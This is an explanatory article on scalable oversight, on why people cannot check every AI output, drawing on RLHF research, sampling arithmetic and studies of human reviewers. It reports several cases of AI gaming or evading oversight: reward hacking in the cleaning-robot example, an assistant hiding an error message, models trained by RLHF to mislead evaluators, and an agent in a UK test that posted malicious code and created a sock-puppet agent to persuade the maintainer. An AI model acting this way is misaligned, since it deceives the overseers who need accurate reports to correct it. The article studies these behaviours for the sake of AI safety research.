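# Can humans supervise AI by checking every output? The objection and the scalable oversight problem

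## The objection, and the answer given in 2016 and 2017

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system well when careful human evaluation is scarce or when people cannot evaluate the system's work. The term also covers methods for doing this, and some writers say "scalable supervision" instead. Researchers usually raise the problem in response to a common objection to worries about AI safety. The objection is that people can check a system's output and reject what is bad, so a system with poorly chosen goals will make little progress toward them.

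Human judgment is first used during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trying things and receiving a number, the reward, that represents how well it did. Training then makes behaviour that received more reward more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A helpful answer or a well-cleaned office has no such score, so developers ask people to judge the system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from these judgments. Usually people judge a limited number of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict how they would judge the rest.

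### The case for human checking

People already accept and reject AI work every day. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave two examples on its podcast in February 2026: a radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a lung scan, and anyone who asks ChatGPT for a text and then decides whether to use it. Training on people's judgments has also worked well. RLHF helped turn language models that only continued text into assistants that answer questions, and even a course reading about its limits, published by TYPE III AUDIO, calls it a powerful technique.

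Lawmakers rely on the same idea. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles already treated human oversight as critical to AI governance, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The EU's AI Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar means. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

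Article 14 supports the objection less than it might seem to. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, and demands a human check on each result only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even that rule has exceptions for some police, migration and border work. The article also mentions the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Laux said on the podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is not effective. He added that the technical standards meant to spell out how a person should oversee a system were still missing.

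In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a careful argument related to the objection in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which distinguishes tools from agents. Both kinds of software first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one; a driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. He thought that even an AI with general intelligence could work this way, that it would be far safer than an agent, and that it would have no reason to trick its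 user.

He allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, in which case safety depends on whether the person reading the display can spot the error. He also expected people to drop some steps of human review once experience showed that the system handled them well, and he did not say that people could check everything. Commenters on the post doubted that tools would stay tools, since autopilots and trading programs are useful because they act faster than a person can.

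Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more recent defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate, highly autonomous species. According to a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they hold that control stays mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. On that view, checking need not be a bottleneck, because much of people's labour will go into it.

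In the strongest version of the objection, people judge many outputs during training, until the system mostly produces work they would approve of. Afterwards they save their attention for the decisions that matter and keep a stop button within reach. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended something close to the first half of this in an essay arguing that AI is easy to control. They wrote that it will be easy to instil human values in future systems, even if those systems think faster than people can directly supervise. One complaint in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to their essay, is that the argument assumes human feedback will stay as dense as it is today, and it may not.

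### Judging in training and approving in use

Checking an AI's output can serve two purposes. During training, a person's verdict changes what the system will do in the future, so a mistaken approval makes more bad results of the same kind likely. When the system is in use, a verdict decides whether one particular output goes ahead, so a mistaken approval lets one bad result through. Training can require a huge number of verdicts, but they usually aren't urgent, whereas a decision during use may require only one verdict but require it immediately.

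In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo draw a similar distinction between supervising AI systems and delegating work to them, and use it to think about how training relates to deployment. Humans currently put effort into both stages. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes how people label behaviour as good or bad during RLHF, sometimes with a chat assistant's help, and how researchers then test the trained model further for unwanted behaviour. Article 14 deals with systems in use, while the best-known statement of the scalable oversight problem is mostly about training.

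### The cleaning robot

That statement comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It lists five practical problems that can lead to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The authors sort the problems by where the design went wrong. A designer may have written down the wrong objective. A designer may also have the right objective and still get bad results because the system learned from poor data or explored dangerously. Scalable oversight lies between these. Here the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but cannot afford to do so often. (The abstract calls the problem "scalable supervision" and the section on it "Scalable Oversight"; the two names mean the same thing.)

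The running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. It would be hard to write down everything its user wants, but the user could judge the result by inspecting it in detail for a few hours and then saying how happy they are. Nobody has hours to spend on every training attempt, so the reward has to come from proxies, quick signals that stand in for the careful evaluation. The paper suggests checking whether the user seems happy on seeing the office and whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

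A robot that scores well on these signals will often have cleaned well, but training rewards whatever raises the score, including behaviour that involves no cleaning. In the paper's example, a designer notices that a robot usually cleans more successfully when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

Amodei and colleagues argue that the gap between proxy and careful evaluation makes two of their other problems worse. One is negative side effects, meaning damage to the surroundings that the objective ignores, such as the robot shorting out an electrical socket while cleaning the floor. The other is reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, such as the robot covering a mess with something it cannot see through. A user who spent a few hours inspecting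 the room would find the dead socket and the hidden mess, but a check for visible dirt would miss both, so a robot trained only on that check has no reason to avoid them.

The paper's other example is smaller but more awkward for the objection. The robot should throw away things that probably belong to nobody and put aside things that might belong to somebody, so it should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone. Checking the floor afterwards cannot show whether it did, because the floor is equally clear with the phone on a shelf or in the bin. The people in the office could judge this very well if asked whether they had lost anything, but the robot cannot keep asking them. The paper asks whether the robot can still learn to do the right thing from infrequent answers. The main proposal is semi-supervised RL, in which the system sees its true reward on only a small share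 of its attempts.

The paper's section on safe exploration, the problem of letting a system try things out without disaster, also considers something closer to human approval during use. A person would check potentially unsafe actions before the system takes them. Amodei and colleagues say that this runs into scalable oversight again, because there may be too many such actions for people to check, or they may come too fast for people to judge. To reduce the number of checks, the system would have to know which of its actions are risky, which is part of what the person was supposed to decide. It would also need something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

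Sometimes the problem with checking every output is the delay. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) reports remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about AI that intercepts incoming missiles, where there may be no time for a human in the loop. Even in less urgent cases, human time is expensive and human responses are slow, as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* observes. It proposes involving a person in each decision with only a small probability, which lets one person oversee many machines but gives up on checking every output.

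### Rob Miles's two videos

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explained the paper to a general audience in 2017 on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. In the transcript on VoiceTube, he compares scalable oversight to starting a new job. The supervisor knows what the newcomer should do, but the newcomer doesn't, and has to work out which questions to ask and how many. Miles says machine learning systems can learn pretty well from a million examples, "but you don't want your robot to ask you a million ...". He says it should ask a few and make good use of the answers.

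Miles emphasises the learner's part in the problem more than the cleaning robot example does. A shortage of human attention is only a problem relative to how much the system needs, and a system that learned more from each answer would need less. He also connects the point to situations unlike anything in training, since a system that could recognise them might ask for help only when they arise.

The conversation also includes a case where human oversight works. An out-of-date satnav shows the car doing 70 miles an hour across a ploughed field, because the road is newer than the map. Miles does not think this matters much, because the satnav is not driving and the driver knows what is wrong and can ignore it. The driver is a good overseer here because the evidence is visible through the windscreen and checking it takes no effort. The objection is most convincing in cases like this one, but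 Miles expects trouble as systems become more important and people depend on them more.

He later returned to the subject in his own series on the 2016 paper. Part 5, "Scalable Supervision", addresses the objection. Its description in the listing *Reward Hacking Reloaded Concrete Problems In Ai Safety Part 3 5* begins with the question "Why can't we just have humans overseeing our AI systems?"

### A cost claim and a judgment claim

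People now answer that question with two claims. The first is that careful human evaluation is too expensive to apply to everything. The second is that people cannot judge some work well at any affordable price. Many defenders of human checking would probably accept the first claim and reject the second.

The 2016 paper argues mainly for the cost claim. It defines the problem as one in which a good evaluation exists but is too expensive to use often, and its examples fit that definition. A user who inspects the office for hours gets the right answer, as do people who know whether they have lost a phone. When the paper mentions actions that people cannot judge, it gives speed as the reason. It comes closest to the judgment claim in its overview of the five problems, which says that systems with direct control over the world, such as machines running industrial processes, can cause harm that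 people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

The judgment claim became prominent later, as language models took on harder work. In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that progress in AI raises the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, but not of the tasks people can reliably evaluate. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where AI can do tasks harder than those people can reliably evaluate. In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said developers could still pay people to judge whether one answer is better than another, or whether an agent harmed someone during a long task, but that eventually this would no longer be true.

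*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same worry about safety research itself. One of its concerns is that AI agents researching how to make AI safe may produce solutions that rest on arguments humans cannot evaluate. A few more hours of inspection would help with the office, but not with an argument like that.

The boundary between the claims is less sharp than this suggests. A commenter on *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather than Qualitative Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that in the central case people could eventually understand any particular piece of an AI system's work, but the time needed is prohibitive. Whether this is a problem of judgment or of cost depends on whether the reviewer has an afternoon or a year.

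The distinction still matters in practice because the remedies differ. If the only obstacle is that checking every output takes too much time or money, developers can check a small sample carefully and learn something reliable about the rest. If the reviewers cannot judge the work, their verdicts on the sample are unreliable too, and a larger sample doesn't help because they can make the same mistake on the added outputs.

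## What checking costs, and how a few checks are made to go further

Suppose a system needs a million attempts to learn a task, and a person needs two hours to inspect the result of each attempt properly. These figures are illustrative, but the cleaning robot's user would have needed at least two hours. Inspecting every attempt would take two million hours, or 1,000 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Inspecting 10% of the attempts would take 100 years, and inspecting 1,000 attempts would take one year.

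A large company could hire 1,000 inspectors for a year, so the total alone doesn't rule out full inspection. But the company would need them again for the next task, and probably each time it retrained the system. Inspecting only 1,000 attempts is far more attractive, provided the system can also learn something from the 999,000 that nobody judged.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris treats oversight as a question of how much limited human labour developers should use to check each action. A reviewer with little time will miss the subtler problems. In one year of work, a reviewer could inspect 1,000 attempts for two hours each, or 24,000 for five minutes each.

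Shlegeris distinguishes two ways oversight can fall short at a given quality of inspection. Throughput is too low when the budget buys too few judgments, and latency is too high when the judgments arrive too late. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput but does little for latency, because a two-hour inspection still takes two hours. Latency matters most when a system is in use, since an agent may have to wait until someone approves its next action. Shlegeris adds that high latency also hurts training in which the system learns from judgments of its latest behaviour.

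Shlegeris also raises a possibility that favours human checking. If larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train them may be with far fewer and much more expensive judgments than developers use now, and two hours per judgment might then be affordable. He calls for research on the question and does not claim to know the answer.

### Learning from attempts that nobody inspects

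In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised RL as their main way to make use of the 999,000 unchecked attempts. The system sees its reward on only a few attempts, but the researchers measure its performance on all of them. In the random variant, chance decides which attempts come with a reward. In the active variant, which Amodei and colleagues considered more interesting, the system asks to see the reward on the attempts that would teach it most, while limiting both its requests and its total training time.

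A simple baseline is to run ordinary RL on only the attempts that have a reward and ignore the rest. In the illustration, that means training on just 1,000 attempts, which Amodei and colleagues expected to be very slow. A good method would learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every attempt had a reward.

Attempts without a reward can help because they still show how the world responds to actions. A robot that has often knocked over a bucket can learn what happens next without anyone judging the result. The system can also use these attempts if it finds proxies that predict the reward and learns when to trust them. In the paper's example, the real reward is a detailed human evaluation. The robot might first learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with that evaluation, and later that checking for visible dirt takes less effort and is still useful. It can then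 learn mostly from these easier checks.

Unlike simply rewarding the robot for a clean-looking floor, this method continues the detailed evaluations, which can expose a bad proxy. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's first reaction no longer matches the later evaluation. The authors therefore expected a system trained this way to avoid hiding messes, assuming the evaluator sometimes looks under the rug.

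"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed starting with very easy tests, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart or swinging up a pendulum. The system would see the reward on only a random 10% of episodes (complete attempts), to test whether it could learn nearly as fast as one that saw the reward every time. Next would come Atari games, where an active learner might work out the scoring by requesting the reward at a few well-chosen moments, such as when enemy ships blow up. In a harder version, the system could change the score on the screen without changing the real one.

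The paper offers two other approaches. In distant supervision, people give the system rough hints or facts about its decisions as a whole instead of judging individual decisions. For example, they might tell it that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In hierarchical RL, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, hands the details to sub-agents and rewards them itself, so people need to judge only the top-level agent.

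### Reward models

A more direct way to fill in the missing rewards is to use a reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They noted that using human feedback directly as the reward would take far too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

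Their method runs three processes at once. An agent learns by ordinary RL, using rewards from the reward model. People watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer, or that the two are equally good or impossible to compare. The reward model learns from these answers and passes updated rewards to the agent, which never receives the answers directly.

To learn from a comparison, the reward model needs a link between rewards and preferences. It gives each moment in a clip a reward and adds these up. If the totals for clips A and B are a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

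exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If the two clips have equal total rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 50%. A lead of 1 for clip A raises it to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made more probable. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons.

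They trained several reward models and asked people mainly about pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this version of the active variant did worse than choosing pairs at random.

With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, the results on seven Atari games were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking other cars. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

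People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their surroundings. The experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of the judges' time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of judgments further would soon bring little benefit.

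This is an impressive answer to the claim about cost, but it required little human time partly because each judgment took only three to five seconds. If a comparison took two hours, 5,500 of them would take 11,000 hours, or five and a half working years. A reward model reduces the number of judgments people have to make, but not the time each one takes.

People also have to keep judging clips during training. When the researchers collected judgments only at the start, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent sometimes behaved strangely as it improved. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The early clips had not covered that behaviour.

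### Where the reward comes from now

Developers of language models have since added other sources of reward, as *RubricHub* (2026) describes. Early methods relied on people comparing answers. Later, developers began to use rewards that a program can check, for example by running tests on code or comparing a maths answer with the known solution. For open-ended work without a known solution, researchers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer. A language model typically judges an answer against each criterion, and the results are combined into a single reward. Rubric rewards therefore depend heavily on the quality of that judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

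Large-scale training now mixes these methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, AI judges and programmatic checks all have a practical role. Reward models based on human preferences remain the broadly applicable option, but they need people to compare outputs and can be hard to interpret.

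During training, a person never sees most outputs. Some rewards come from a reward model, which judges outputs by predicting human judgment. Others come from an AI judge applying a rubric, which may not come from a person either, since *RubricHub* is a dataset of automatically generated rubrics. The model can also learn to exploit any defect in the rubric, as *RubricCraft* (2026) notes. In much current training, people still choose the standard and inspect some of the results, as defenders of human checking can point out, but this is a weaker safeguard than a person looking at each output and rejecting the bad ones.

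### Review in use

A person can more plausibly look at each output once a system is in use, because there are fewer outputs and someone wants to use them. Even so, AI can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product.

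The company reached that point after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

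If those shares also start from early 2025, people reviewed well over twice as many changes as before, but about nine times as many went through without human review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

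He and colleagues found no decline in software quality on the measures they had. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature.

The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and that the share of reversals can fall just because the total grows. AI review was also expanding as human review shrank, so the study cannot show whether the missing human reviews were unnecessary or the AI reviewers made up for them. Still, the company substantially reduced human checking without obvious damage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea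 that safety depends on a person reading every change.

Review at the software company became less complete as the work piled up, whereas a pilot in Utah was designed from the start to reduce review over time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health began offering AI-issued first prescriptions for acne there in October 2026, with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a sample, plus every case with a side effect or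 an escalation.

Accounts of the sample differ. ABC News reports a monthly review of 10% of prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample. To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The risks are fairly low because the system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's outputs, which gives it a reason to be careful even when nobody is reviewing.

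The consumer group Public Citizen had already objected to pilots of this design in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (May 2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Whether that matters depends on which errors the occasional reviews would find.

### What a sample misses

If a share p of outputs is harmful and a reviewer checks n at random, the chance of seeing at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here, 1 − p is the chance that one output is harmless, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n are. The formula assumes that harmful outputs occur independently and that the reviewer recognises them.

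| Harmful outputs | Chance that 500 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 30,000 |

Frequent errors show up quickly. In an earlier Utah pilot, AI recommended whether to renew existing prescriptions, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At that rate, checking a few dozen cases would usually reveal some disagreement.

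Rare errors are harder to detect. If one acne prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, a group of 500 patients receiving one prescription each would still have no serious events about 61% of the time. Requiring no serious adverse events can catch a dangerous system, but passing that test is only weak evidence against harms this rare. For harms of one in 10,000, the 30,000 checks in the table would take 30 working years at two hours each.

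A small random sample can show roughly how often outputs are harmful, but it misses most of the harmful ones. Among a million outputs with a harmful rate of one in 10,000, about 100 are harmful. A random 10% sample would contain about ten of those, enough for a rough estimate of the rate, and the other 90 would go unchecked. Sampling works well when errors are frequent and people can undo them, because it shows what needs fixing before much lasting damage occurs. A team can reverse a bad code change, and a patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin. If a single error could kill someone or release private records, someone or something has to check each risky action before it happens.

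Reviewers can find more harmful outputs than they would by checking at random if a warning signal shows them where to look. Suppose a signal flags 1% of the million outputs, including half of the 100 harmful ones. One in 200 flagged outputs is harmful, so 500 checks among them have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. These checks cannot find the other half of the harmful outputs, because the signal doesn't flag them.

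A reviewer who never misses a harmful output needs to check about 30,000 random outputs to have a 95% chance of catching a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful outputs they see, they need to check about 60,000.

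## What human checkers miss

Even if a developer could afford to have a person check every output, some errors would get through. Reviewers may look too briefly or in the wrong place. They may also lack the knowledge to recognise an error, or never see the facts that would reveal it. When their approval is also used to train the model, training reinforces the errors they tend to approve.

### Inattention

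Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, meaning an error that triggers no warning and passes the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

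In the billing task, for example, the flawed program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished program 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking whether they were sure would have exposed few of the mistakes.

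In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23 cases, the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another 40, participants examined a specific risk, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence of the defect. Participants overlooked what the evidence meant in five of these cases, and in four others they recognised the defect but didn't fix it. Including those four, they recognised about 45% of the defects.

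Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the difference may be time spent on the repair. The six beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the resolution rate.

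Feedback may help people catch silent defects. After the first round, participants saw how their programs had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of that. Their confidence hardly changed. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it is right, a more reliable system will be harder to supervise, because its reviewers will go longer without a reminder to be careful.

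The 39% figure is an average over six defects the researchers chose, with individual catch rates ranging from 8% to 75%. The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt low-stakes. Professionals reviewing a product they are responsible for might do better, but they would often have much more code to read.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and reviewers catch 39% of them. About 30 flawed outputs pass, so about 3% of accepted outputs are flawed, compared with 5% without review. A second, independent reviewer with the same catch rate would leave about 19 if every flaw were equally hard to find. But some flaws are much harder to find than others. In one of the study's tasks, the program merged back-to-back classes in a timetable as if they overlapped, and 11 of 12 participants failed to resolve it. At that rate, two independent reviewers would both miss such a defect about 84%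 of the time.

### Missing knowledge and missing facts

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a similar test with experienced raters. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve university-educated raters with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that they had deliberately changed some of its scores by at least two points.

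The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors. On average, raters caught 44% of them, meaning they gave the altered score an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the scores that were roughly right. Bigger errors were easier to spot, with raters catching 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

This was a small test of how people check an AI's judgments, and a wrong score for pacing is more debatable than a bug in a program. The raters' own scores agreed only moderately with one another. In other ways the test was fairly easy, because the raters had already scored the videos themselves and the researchers had removed planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone. Scoring the videos first may have protected the raters against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing view.

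False alarms add to the work of checking. If reviewers with these rates checked the same 1,000 outputs, they would catch 22 of the 50 flawed ones and wrongly object to 95 of the 950 good ones. Fewer than one in five of their objections would be correct, so someone would have to check the objections as well.

Human checkers can miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA replication in an early stage of the division, when it happens beforehand. Nobody had planted this error. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake. The raters could have caught it by asking a biologist, but probably not by watching the video again.

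Even an expert cannot judge what they cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log of the results. Two attempts at the installation fail, but in one the assistant suppresses the error message. The evaluator prefers the cleaner log, so training rewards the assistant for hiding the failure.

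A more suspicious evaluator would not reward a silent log, but may reward unnecessary output instead. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An evaluator who takes silence to mean that the installation was skipped will reward the assistant for printing a long log, even though the evaluator would rather not read one.

Lang and colleagues call hiding the failure "deceptive inflation" and printing the unwanted log "overjustification". They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator differs from the behaviour that is best, the former must involve at least one of these. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. Its central idea fits in one line:

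apparent quality = real quality + overestimate − underestimate.

The last two terms are the evaluator's average errors in each direction. The best-looking behaviour appears better than the best behaviour but is actually worse. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less. The second is called overjustification, because the system gave up real quality to make a better impression. Either can happen without the system intending to deceive.

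The paper's experiments used simulated evaluators in very simple settings. When the training method accounted for what the evaluator could see and believed, it found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not. In practice, though, developers don't know exactly what evaluators believe. And if two outcomes look identical to an evaluator, feedback may never reveal which one the evaluator would prefer. Showing people everything would solve this, but a real log can run to thousands of lines, and reading it brings back the problem of how much human time checking takes.

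### Training that favours convincing mistakes

An output that fools the evaluator earns the same reward as a good one, so training makes both more likely. In a 2017 case that Lang and colleagues mention, researchers used people's judgments to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand moved between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the people judging the video approved.

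This means that a catch rate measured before training may not last. Suppose a system makes 50 errors, half of them like the refund error, which participants caught 75% of the time, and half like the timetable error, which they caught 8% of the time. Reviewers catch about 21. Training penalises the refund errors about nine times as often as the timetable errors. If it eliminates the refund errors and leaves the timetable errors alone, the system makes 25 errors and reviewers catch about two. A developer who counts caught errors would see a fall of about 90%, although the true number has only halved.

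Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure such an effect with small language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers compared these verdicts with answers and tests that people had produced without a time limit.

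RLHF raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators also approved wrong outputs more often:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

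The evaluators put in no less effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and flawed ones often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) later reported serious problems with the experiment: the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models were not given the passages at all. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible, but could not check it against the text. The original paper's first author defended leaving out the passages by pointing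 out that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either.

Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model, supplying the full passages, switching to a newer language model and making some other changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. The numbers in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, though Chandna and colleagues still accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The failure fits Lang and colleagues' analysis better, because a grader can't reward accuracy without seeing the source.

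Other evidence suggests that training can increase both approval and misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with the evaluators' top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On questions about political neutrality, it also modestly increased misleading language, with vague "weasel words" becoming about 10% more frequent and literally true but misleading statements about 4% more frequent.

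Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Paul Christiano's concern that RLHF gives AI systems an incentive to score well rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the paper on the 2017 experiments with human preferences, was lecturing in Toronto in November 2026. He described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and met resistance from the project's maintainer. The agent then created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. A reviewer in that position has to judge the code and also work out who is really recommending it.

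*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an expert as saying that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If a system can tell which outputs people will check, the checked outputs may be weak evidence about the rest, even if reviewers judge every one correctly.

### Reviewing safety research written by AI

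*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers plans in which people and AI agents would gather evidence about how safe the next model is and combine it into an overall safety assessment. Much of this work has no clear test of success. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on one model shows about a more capable one.

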